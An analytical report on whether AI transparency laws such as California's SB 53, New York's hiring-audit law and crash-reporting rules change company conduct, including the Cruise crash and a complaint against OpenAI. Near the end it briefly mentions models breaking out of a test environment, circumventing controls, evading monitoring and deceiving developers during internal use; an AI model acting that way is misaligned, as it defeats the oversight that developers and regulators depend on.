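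Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. It also describes how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents. The voluntary policy in force at the time had formal thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for AI that could automate AI research. It listed cyberattacks only as an area needing more investigation, so their inclusion as a full category was new.

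However, a developer can publish new text without changing its conduct. Anthropic said much of its compliance framework had evolved from practices it had followed for years. It may have tested its models' hacking abilities just as thoroughly before it described the tests in a legal document.

Having two documents may also reduce Anthropic's legal risk, although the company did not give this as a reason. If only the compliance framework counts under SB 53, Anthropic could break a promise in the voluntary policy without being fined, and could weaken that policy without publishing the justification SB 53 requires for changes.

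But keeping the voluntary policy separate from the legally required framework might be good for safety. If every promise were enforceable, Anthropic's lawyers might remove the ambitious ones. The law may also cover the voluntary policy, though. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, which could describe both documents, and its ban on misleading statements applies to what Anthropic writes in either.

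### How much the frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) provides the best baseline for judging SB 53, because it scored the twelve published frameworks just before the law took effect. It used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

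The researchers also calculated that a company matching the best existing framework on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal by copying commitments that a competitor had already made.

| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best existing commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who makes safety decisions and who checks them | 20% | 75% |
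| Measures to reduce risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and deciding what is acceptable | 17% | 39% |

The gap is largest in governance, perhaps because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while the science of measuring AI risk is still new. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. All twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

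A low score does not prove that a company is careless. Stelling and colleagues assessed companies' written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do. Scoring also involved judgement, and the criteria build on an approach that one of the researchers helped develop. A company with a different but reasonable approach could lose marks.

The findings on vague language matter more for SB 53 because the law penalises developers for violating their own frameworks. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. A company that says it may consider a pause complies with its framework even if it decides against one. The law could encourage such language, since a precise commitment is easier to violate.

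SB 53 addresses one weakness the study identified. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat. Large developers must now publish a justification for any material change. A company can still weaken its framework, but critics will have a stated reason to challenge. Scoring the frameworks again on the same criteria would show whether they have become stronger since the law took effect.

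### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers a longer period. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can adapt. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about how they build their models, the models themselves and how people use them. The index has had three editions, and there appears to be none from 2026.

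| Edition | Companies | Mean score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

For the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers looked for public information themselves. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that Meta came first and Amazon last, with 12 points, and that the researchers hoped the ranking would motivate companies to improve. For the 2024 edition, they asked companies to submit reports. On average, companies revealed previously unpublished information on 16.6 indicators. These disclosures make up most of the 21-point rise in the mean score, though the two editions did not cover the same companies. No law required the disclosures; companies made them because the researchers asked, and perhaps because a public ranking would follow.

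The fall in 2025 is partly due to changes in method. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators harder to satisfy, added new ones and focused more on companies' practices. It also scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without them, the mean would have been about 50, so they account for roughly half of the 17-point fall.

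Companies also cooperated less. Of those the researchers contacted, 30% agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. The researchers collected the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and the French developer Mistral, both of which had submitted reports the year before. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, perhaps partly because it didn't submit its own report. But Anthropic's score fell by less than 10 points, and Meta's fell by 29 even though Meta did submit a report.

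IBM and Writer, which sell AI to businesses, improved their transparency scores on the index. Companies that sell only to businesses scored much higher than the others, especially for disclosing how they build their models. Perhaps business customers ask for this information before they sign a contract. If so, customers may already be getting companies to disclose information that SB 53 does not require.

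All three editions came out before SB 53 took effect, so none can measure what it changed. The 2025 edition appeared four months after the EU's duties began, but the EU could not yet enforce them, and much of the information they require goes only to the regulator. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) disclose in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the researchers had finalised the scores.

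Future editions of the index may not reveal much about SB 53 either, because the law covers different information. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and xAI were among six companies that scored no points for basic information about their models, which includes size and architecture. SB 53 does not require developers to publish a model's size or architecture, so a developer could comply fully and still get a low score.

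### Changes in testing, safeguards and release dates

The changes described so far are to documents, and there appears to be no recorded case of a developer adding a test, strengthening a safeguard or delaying a release because SB 53 or the EU rules required it to publish something.

This is weak evidence that the laws have failed. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and companies rarely explain why they ran a test or postponed a release. The evidence may also be confidential. If a developer found a problem while preparing its quarterly summary of internal risks and then fixed it, only the company and a few state officials might know.

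SB 53 also requires companies to do things other than publish, such as provide an anonymous channel for safety staff. Any harm these channels prevent would not be a result of public visibility, so a before-and-after study that credited every improvement to transparency would overstate the effect of publication.

Ziosi and colleagues argue that California needs to strengthen outside evaluation of AI models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also assume that the state can still influence how detailed frameworks are. A requirement to report specific test results would make changes in testing much easier to see.

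### The face-analysis audit

The clearest evidence that publicity can change an AI product comes from a case that predates these laws and involved no legal duty. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii made most of its mistakes on darker-skinned women, and the paper named all three companies.

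Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
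|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4% |

The second audit shows that the named companies improved a great deal and ended up with lower error rates than Amazon and Kairos. People sometimes cite this as proof that the named companies improved more than those two, but Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, so nobody knows whether they had improved too.

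The comparison also covers only five companies. If naming made no difference and the researchers had picked the three named companies at random, those three would still have had the lowest error rates one time in ten. The companies may also have tuned their software to photographs like the ones in the test. Even so, error rates fell sharply within months at all three named companies, so the audit probably had some effect.

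Amazon disputed the second audit, arguing that the researchers had tested a different function from the one police would use to identify people. In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its software, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until there was a federal law governing its use. The audits had helped make the technology controversial, but the protests were probably the immediate cause of these decisions.

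The audit had all four features that seem to help disclosure work in other industries, including a standard measure, which safety frameworks lack. Its success is therefore weak evidence that the frameworks will change conduct.

### Why cause is hard to establish

If frameworks become stronger in 2027, it will be hard to show that the laws caused the improvement. Researchers could compare fracking in states with and without disclosure rules, but a framework published for California is available everywhere. The New York and Illinois laws will also apply to the same companies, so the different start dates will help researchers very little.

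Researchers compared water utilities on either side of a threshold, but there are too few frontier developers to do the same with SB 53's revenue threshold. Developers below it are also only partly exempt, since they must still publish a basic transparency report.

AI developers may also have acted early, as food companies did before nutrition labels became compulsory. Several prepared their first frameworks in 2024, while California was debating SB 1047, and may have hoped to make the bill seem unnecessary.

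EU law overlaps with California's. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the EU code in 2025, and xAI signed only its safety chapter. New material in a framework published that winter could therefore respond to either jurisdiction's rules. Meta refused to sign, but the AI Act still applies to it, so its case doesn't isolate the effect of California's law.

The models have also changed quickly. Ziosi and colleagues note that in the year after California passed SB 53, models found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities. A sensible developer would have tested more carefully for hacking ability in 2026 even without a new law.

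## What companies using AI did when they had to report: hiring tools and driverless cars

SB 53 is less than a year old, but some companies that use AI have had to report for much longer. New York City began enforcing its rules on automated hiring tools in July 2023. California has collected data on tests of self-driving cars since 2014, and federal regulators began requiring crash reports in 2021. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter has required project creators to disclose their use of AI since August 2023. This is a platform rule, not a law, but researchers have measured how the public responded to it.

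### Bias audits in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use certain automated tools to decide whom to hire or promote. Once a year, an independent auditor must check whether the tool's results differ by sex, race or ethnicity. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio:

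impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median.

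US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group, though such a ratio does not prove illegal discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, but rejected applicants could then cite the figure in a lawsuit.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, point out that such a lawsuit could cost far more than the fines for publishing nothing. Those fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which they estimate adds up to at most $547,500 a year. An employer with a bad result may therefore be better off illegally withholding it.

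### Employers that decide the law does not apply

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices on the websites of 391 employers, as a job seeker might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking what the students found and emailing the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

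These low numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. The law could therefore apply to one employer and not to another that uses the same software. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders cannot see how it uses the tool.

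Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an employer has published nothing and outsiders cannot tell whether it has broken the law. The employer may not use such a tool, or it may have an audit that it prefers to keep private. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The students may also have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants.

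The published results looked surprisingly good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with two low ratios before the students began their search. This suggests that employers tended to withhold bad results, although the 386 ratios came from only 13 different reports.

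Gerchick and colleagues later collected a larger set of 116 audits published by November 2024, and found that 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible, since an audit contains many ratios and is counted here if even one is low. Some employers do, therefore, publish unflattering figures. But few publish any figures at all, and the researchers found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

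### What the audits leave uncertain

Most audits lack data on the sex or race of some applicants, which can change the result a great deal. Suppose that in the earlier example another 25 people applied without stating their sex. If all 25 were women and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for women would be 40 / 125 = 0.32 and their impact ratio would be 0.64. If the tool advanced all 25, the rate would be 65 / 125 = 0.52 and the ratio would be 1.04. The published ratio would be 0.8 in both cases, so readers couldn't tell from it whether women were at a serious disadvantage or none at all.

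Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the real audits. In the worst case, where all the missing applicants belonged to one group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That case is unlikely, and the share falls to 28% if the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the other applicants.

Some audits have more basic problems. The law allows auditors to use test data when there are too few real applicants, and one audit used applicant scores from a random-number generator. Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same software, so an employer can post an audit with little or no data on its own applicants.

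These problems make it almost impossible to tell whether hiring became fairer. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 but found matching 2024 reports for only 13. Some employers or auditors had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address. Other new reports reused data from the same period as the old ones, and the researchers could not tell whether a tool had changed without version numbers.

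In the one clear report of a change in conduct, an employer told Wright and colleagues that it complied with the law by not using automated tools for jobs based in New York, though it used them elsewhere. It is unknown whether this helped applicants, and the law does not require audits of the human recruiters who do the work instead.

### Enforcement in New York

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, mostly in response to complaints. Its head at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Mayuga described the department's approach as "education-first" and said it had not received many complaints.

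The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings. The department had found one problem in 32 companies' bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the department.

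The department received only two complaints about such tools in that period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). Even apart from the misdirected calls, the low number is poor evidence of good conduct. Rejected applicants usually cannot tell that software ranked the applications, so an employer that fails to post a notice also makes a complaint less likely.

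The department has since promised to handle complaints better and, where appropriate, to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In a speech last autumn, he emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor has given the department more money, staff and technical capacity, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

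The duties have changed little. In May 2026, a council member proposed an AI oversight office within the department. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) only orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they published in 2025. In August 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) was still describing "enforcement gaps".

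Stricter enforcement would be a useful natural experiment because it would raise the chance of a penalty without changing the duty to disclose. If many more employers then published audits, that would suggest that a good number had been ignoring the law or interpreting it in their own favor. If few did, perhaps the law doesn't apply to most of the employers that have published nothing.

### California's disengagement reports

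A disengagement occurs when a self-driving car being tested switches from autonomous to manual control. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has required companies to report their disengagements and test miles each year. Journalists soon used the ratio of the two to rank the companies.

The rankings meant little because companies counted different things. Companies had to report when the technology failed or when safety required the driver to take over, and each company had to judge what safety required. Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, replayed takeovers in a simulator to see what would have happened if the driver had done nothing. Its first report, which covered the period up to November 2015, listed 341 disengagements, including 69 takeovers for safety, in about 424,000 miles.

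Apple reported a disengagement about every 1.1 miles for 2018 and about every 118 miles for 2019. It had switched from counting nearly every takeover to counting only those it considered important, which probably explains most of the hundredfold improvement.

Companies also tested on different routes, which made their reports even harder to compare. In 2019 the Chinese company Baidu reported 6 disengagements in 108,300 miles, a lower rate than Waymo's 110 in 1.45 million. A company that tests on quiet suburban roads should have fewer disengagements per mile than one that tests in central San Francisco, even if its software is worse. A company also looks worse by this measure when its test drivers intervene early, as a careful company would want them to.

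The duty also had gaps. It applied to testing but not to commercial service, so companies had to report less once their cars began carrying paying passengers. Tesla reported little or no autonomous testing in most years because it classified its system as driver assistance, for which the human driver remains responsible. As with Local Law 144, a company's own description of its technology could determine whether it had to report.

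In April 2025 the DMV proposed replacing the disengagement count with reports on failures of the driving system, cars that get stuck on the road, and hard braking. Hard braking is easier to compare across companies because a sensor can measure it without anyone having to decide what a test driver should have done. But it is an imperfect measure of safety, since a car may brake hard to avoid a child or because its software has mistaken a shadow for one.

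### Federal crash reports

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving. The order also covers driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's if they were on within 30 seconds of the crash. Under the original version, companies had to report a serious crash within a day of learning about it and send an update after ten days. They had to report minor crashes of fully automated cars monthly. Companies that fail to report can be fined more than $20,000 a day.

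A crash is easier to define than a disengagement, but companies' crash totals are still hard to compare. NHTSA's first release, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems over about ten months, including 273 involving Teslas. The regulator warned against using the numbers to rank companies. Tesla's cars automatically send crash data to the company, while some other manufacturers learn of a crash only if a customer complains. The order also does not require companies to report how many miles their cars have driven, so a large fleet can look more dangerous than a small one.

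NHTSA relaxed the order with effect from 16 June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report a serious crash. They have to report minor crashes of fully automated cars only if the property damage is at least $1,000, and they no longer have to report a crash involving driver assistance just because the car was towed away. NHTSA said the changes would reduce unnecessary paperwork. Comparisons of crash totals from before and after June 2025 have to account for these changes, or safety will seem to have improved even if it hasn't.

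Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold parts of a report from the public as confidential business information, including the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Tesla has routinely withheld all of these, whereas Waymo has published its written accounts. When *The Washington Post* sued for the missing information, Tesla argued in 2025 that competitors could use it to judge how well each version of its software worked, which safety researchers also want to know.

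NHTSA, the regulator, sees the full reports and has acted on them. In October 2024 it began investigating about 2.4 million Teslas after the company reported four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust in which its driver-assistance system had been on. One of them killed a pedestrian.

An investigation of Waymo provides better evidence of a change in conduct. NHTSA opened it in May 2024, based partly on reports filed under the order, after Waymo cars hit gates, chains and other obstacles. Waymo updated its software later that year and formally recalled 1,212 vehicles in May 2025. But Waymo's cars record their own collisions, so the company knew about the problem before the regulator did, and the reports may only have led it to fix the problem sooner.

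### The Cruise crash

A crash that a company reported dishonestly is the best test of what a reporting duty adds. Cruise, owned by General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In August 2023 a state regulator allowed it to charge for rides across the city at any hour.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The driver fled. The Cruise car braked but ran over the woman and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Firefighters freed her from under the car, and she survived with severe injuries.

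Cruise told journalists that a human driver had caused the crash, which was true, but did not mention the dragging. It kept giving much the same account after staff had seen the full video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October.

At those meetings, Cruise staff played the video, intending to show it without explaining it. A poor internet connection interrupted the playback, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. The DMV later said it had seen only the part up to the car's first stop and had learned of the rest from another government agency. It received the complete footage on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video at the first meeting.

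Cruise also had to file a written report under the federal order. The report it sent NHTSA the day after the crash left out the dragging, and so did the ten-day update.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the vehicles were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds after a collision, and its chief executive resigned. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and hostility towards regulators but did not find that staff had set out to mislead them.

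The fines came much later:

| Authority | Date | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 | A false report to a federal investigation |

Prosecutors deferred the criminal charge against Cruise under an agreement in which the company admitted filing the false report. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on it, and later moved the remaining work into driver assistance for its own cars. GM cited growing competition and the time and money the business would need. Cruise had lost a year of progress and much public trust because of the crash, but the crash may not have been the only reason for the closure.

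### What the reporting duty added

Police and firefighters were at the scene, and a driverless car on top of a pedestrian would have been in the news by morning, so the reporting duty did not reveal the crash. Cruise left the dragging out of its report, and officials learned of it from the video and from each other.

The duty required Cruise to put its account in writing by a deadline, so regulators could later compare it with the footage. Without the federal order, Cruise could have said nothing to NHTSA until the agency asked. Both federal penalties, about $2 million of the $2.1 million in fines, depended on what Cruise had written, which was much easier to punish than a vague conversation in a meeting would have been.

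But losing the permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines did, and the DMV could have suspended them for the crash alone if it judged the cars unsafe. If Cruise had immediately explained the dragging and withdrawn the faulty software, it might have kept its permits, or at least regained them sooner, though this is hard to know. Either way, the DMV could stop the service within weeks because Cruise needed its permission to operate.

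The case also shows the limits of deterrence. Cruise's staff left out the dragging even though the company had a lot to lose and the video made the omission easy to prove. If Quinn Emanuel was right that they did not plan to deceive anyone, a larger fine might have made little difference, because they may have been too preoccupied with correcting the impression that their car had caused the crash to think about penalties.

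### Kickstarter's AI disclosures

Since 29 August 2023, Kickstarter has required creators to state whether and how they use AI. Their answers appear in a "Use of AI" section on the project's page. Backers, the people who pledge money, can respond at once by choosing another project. In *How to Disclose?*, Wang and Liang (2026) measured how backers responded.

The study covers 35,832 projects that ended between August 2022 and August 2024. Wang and Liang identified projects that probably involved AI by searching titles and descriptions for words such as "machine learning" and "ChatGPT". After the rule came in, the money these projects raised fell by 39.8% and their number of backers fell by 23.9%, relative to all other projects. The two groups had followed similar trends in the year before the rule, which supports the comparison.

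Disclosure may not have caused the whole decline, because interest in AI was changing quickly during these two years. If backers grew tired of AI projects after August 2023, or if many weaker ones joined the site, the resulting drop would look like an effect of the rule. Many of the projects the study classified as AI-related also seem to have disclosed nothing. About 15% of all projects contained one of the keywords, but only 6% of those that ended after the rule took effect disclosed any use of AI. Some creators may have mentioned AI without using it in a way the rule covered, while others may have used it without disclosing it.

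Wang and Liang also used a language model to classify how creators worded their disclosures. Projects raised more money when the disclosure was specific about what the AI did and when it sounded personal and honest, but less when it was very enthusiastic. Projects in which AI did most of the creative work raised about 55% less than those that disclosed a smaller role for it.

To test whether the wording itself mattered, the researchers ran four online experiments with 318 people and excluded 52 of them for misjudging the wording they had read. Participants rated their willingness to pledge on a seven-point scale.

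| Feature of the disclosure | Average willingness to pledge when high | Average willingness to pledge when low |
|---|---|---|
| Role of AI in the project | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Detail and clarity | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Personal, honest tone | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Enthusiasm | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The differences are large, and the researchers assigned the versions at random, so the wording probably affected how people felt. But each version had only about 40 readers, who were not spending their own money. Every version also contained a disclosure, so the experiments do not show how much disclosing AI hurts a creator compared with saying nothing.

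These results give creators who disclose a reason to be specific, which is what Kickstarter wants. But they also give creators who relied heavily on AI a reason to describe its role as minor, and backers usually have no way to check. Wang and Liang measured what backers did, not whether creators used less AI after the rule, so the study doesn't provide evidence that the rule changed creators' conduct.

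### How the four regimes compare

| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Who checks | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Employers that judge their tool to be covered | A yearly bias audit | An auditor the employer hires; the city, rarely | Up to $1,500 per violation per day |
| California disengagement reports | Companies testing self-driving cars | Failures, and takeovers the company considers necessary for safety | Nobody routinely | Loss of the testing permit |
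| Federal crash order | Manufacturers and operators | Crashes above a set level of severity | NHTSA, using evidence such as video and police reports | Daily fines; prosecution for false reports |
| Kickstarter's AI rule | Project creators | Any use of AI in the project | Kickstarter | Suspension of the project |

Only the federal crash order has produced reasonably good evidence of safer conduct, namely investigations followed by software changes. But no researcher has compared companies that had to report under the order with similar companies that did not. Local Law 144 has led to a modest number of audits and led one employer to stop using its hiring tools for New York jobs. The disengagement reports cover a decade, but it is hard to tell from them whether any company became safer.

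A crash leaves evidence that the company does not control, such as an injured person, a damaged car or a witness with a phone. This gives crash reporting an advantage that has little to do with how regulators wrote the order. When software ranks an applicant too low to interview, there is no such evidence. Many of the incidents that SB 53 covers would be closer to the hiring case, since a model that deceives its developer during internal use may leave evidence only on the developer's own computers.

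## Selective disclosure: what gets left out

When the only evidence of a problem is on a developer's own computers, the developer can leave the problem out of its reports without writing anything false. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that staying silent should not help a company, because readers will think badly of it, so almost every company will choose to disclose. If that were true of AI, there would be little need for laws such as SB 53.

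### Why silence should defeat itself

Suppose companies' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its own score and can publish it or say nothing. Readers who know nothing else will guess that a silent company scores 50, the average, so every company above 50 gains by publishing. The companies still silent must then score between 0 and 50, so readers lower their guess to 25, and so on.

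| Round | Readers' guess about a silent company | Companies that gain by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Those above 50 |
| 2 | 25 | Those above 25 |
| 3 | 12.5 | Those above 12.5 |
| 4 | 6.25 | Those above 6.25 |

The guess keeps halving until only a company with a score of zero has no reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling. The argument assumes that publishing costs nothing, that companies publish only the truth, and that readers know each company has a score and draw the right conclusion from silence.

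If publishing has a cost, some companies stay silent. Suppose the cost is worth c points, and a company with score t is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. The companies below t stay silent, and their average score is t/2. The company at t gets t − c if it publishes and t/2 if it stays silent, so t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c. If the cost is 10 points, every company scoring below 20 stays silent.

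Silence is also safer when readers do not know whether a score exists. The accounting researcher Ronald Dye analysed this problem in 1985. Suppose a share u of companies never ran the test and cannot prove that they didn't. Companies that did run it will stay silent if they score below

t = 100 × √u / (1 + √u)

If a quarter of companies never ran the test, t is about 33. Half of the silent companies have no score and would average 50 if tested, while the other half are hiding scores that average about 17. Readers cannot tell them apart and guess 33 for each, so a company that scored 10 looks much better by saying nothing. If half of companies never ran the test, t rises to 41. A bad result is therefore easier to hide when fewer companies in an industry run the test.

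*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested how people react to silence in a laboratory game. Senders could disclose or withhold private information, and receivers had to judge what it was. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence, and senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average.

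Receivers made this mistake when they did not get repeated feedback. People who read AI safety reports rarely get any, because unpublished test results seldom come to light. Investors and journalists may be more suspicious than the players in an experiment, but they still need to know there is something to suspect. VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

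### Tests that outsiders do not know about

Readers of AI safety reports often cannot tell whether a developer ran a test. Google's safety framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings meaningful new capabilities. In February 2026, Google released an updated version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which scored 84.6% on a benchmark of symbolic reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

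Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety promises, asked Google whether it had published safety evaluations for Deep Think. Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had carried out further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. The group learned of these further evaluations only by asking twice, and Google shared its conclusion but not the results.

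Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this new model. That would make the omission more serious, but the inference is based on the timing.

### The Astra complaint

In September 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. The complaint concerns a framework OpenAI published in May to comply with the law. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and sets out three tiers of increasing danger for each except manipulation. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of the risks.

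OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. Under that framework it rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyberattacks, so it was not simply hiding bad news. But the Midas Project says the voluntary framework does not include an assessment of loss of control. OpenAI had disclosed only two months earlier that its models had broken out of a test environment.

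OpenAI's May *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and that it publishes "details of these assessments" when a model launches. But the framework does not expressly commit OpenAI to publishing a tier. OpenAI uses tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. It could therefore defend leaving out the tiers more easily than it could defend publishing no loss-of-control assessment at all.

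OpenAI did publish some related findings in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, which reports that Astra was much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as circumventing controls. The law firm ZwillGen says a system card can serve as the transparency report that SB 53 requires, so OpenAI might argue that findings like these are the assessment it promised. However, a comparison with an older model does not give readers the same information as a tier, because a model could misbehave less often than its predecessor and still be better at evading monitoring when it does.

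OpenAI may have assigned tiers and withheld the results. If it never assigned any, it may not have followed its own framework, or it may have decided that tiers were not practicable. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened. The difference matters legally because leaving out a completed assessment of catastrophic risk could break SB 53's rules on transparency reports, even if the framework never promised to publish it.

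### California's training-data law

AB 2013, another California law, has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data covering twelve topics, as Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) explains. The topics include where the data came from, whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work, and whether the developer bought or licensed it.

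Anthropic and OpenAI were working to comply by mid-2026, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by CAIDP, a group that supports the law. The summaries can give people only a starting point. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained its chatbot Grok on a particular drawing. A summary may name a source and say when the developer collected the data, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

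xAI sued California three days before the law took effect. It called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and said that datasets are valuable because they are not public, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Its claims rest on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments (IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*). The First limits the government's power to compel speech, and the Fifth requires it to pay for private property that it takes.

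In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out that the judge did not rule that the law is constitutional. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. The Knight Institute, which defends free speech, filed a brief supporting the law. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that transparency laws can break large companies' monopoly on information about their systems and help users make informed decisions.

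The summaries seem unlikely to be both too vague to help an illustrator and detailed enough to destroy a trade secret, although a rival developer with its own data team might learn a good deal from details that an illustrator couldn't use.

### The three "disclosure fallacies"

Shen and colleagues use AB 2013 and similar rules to describe three fallacies in data transparency laws. They call these the specification gap, the enforcement gap and the impact gap.

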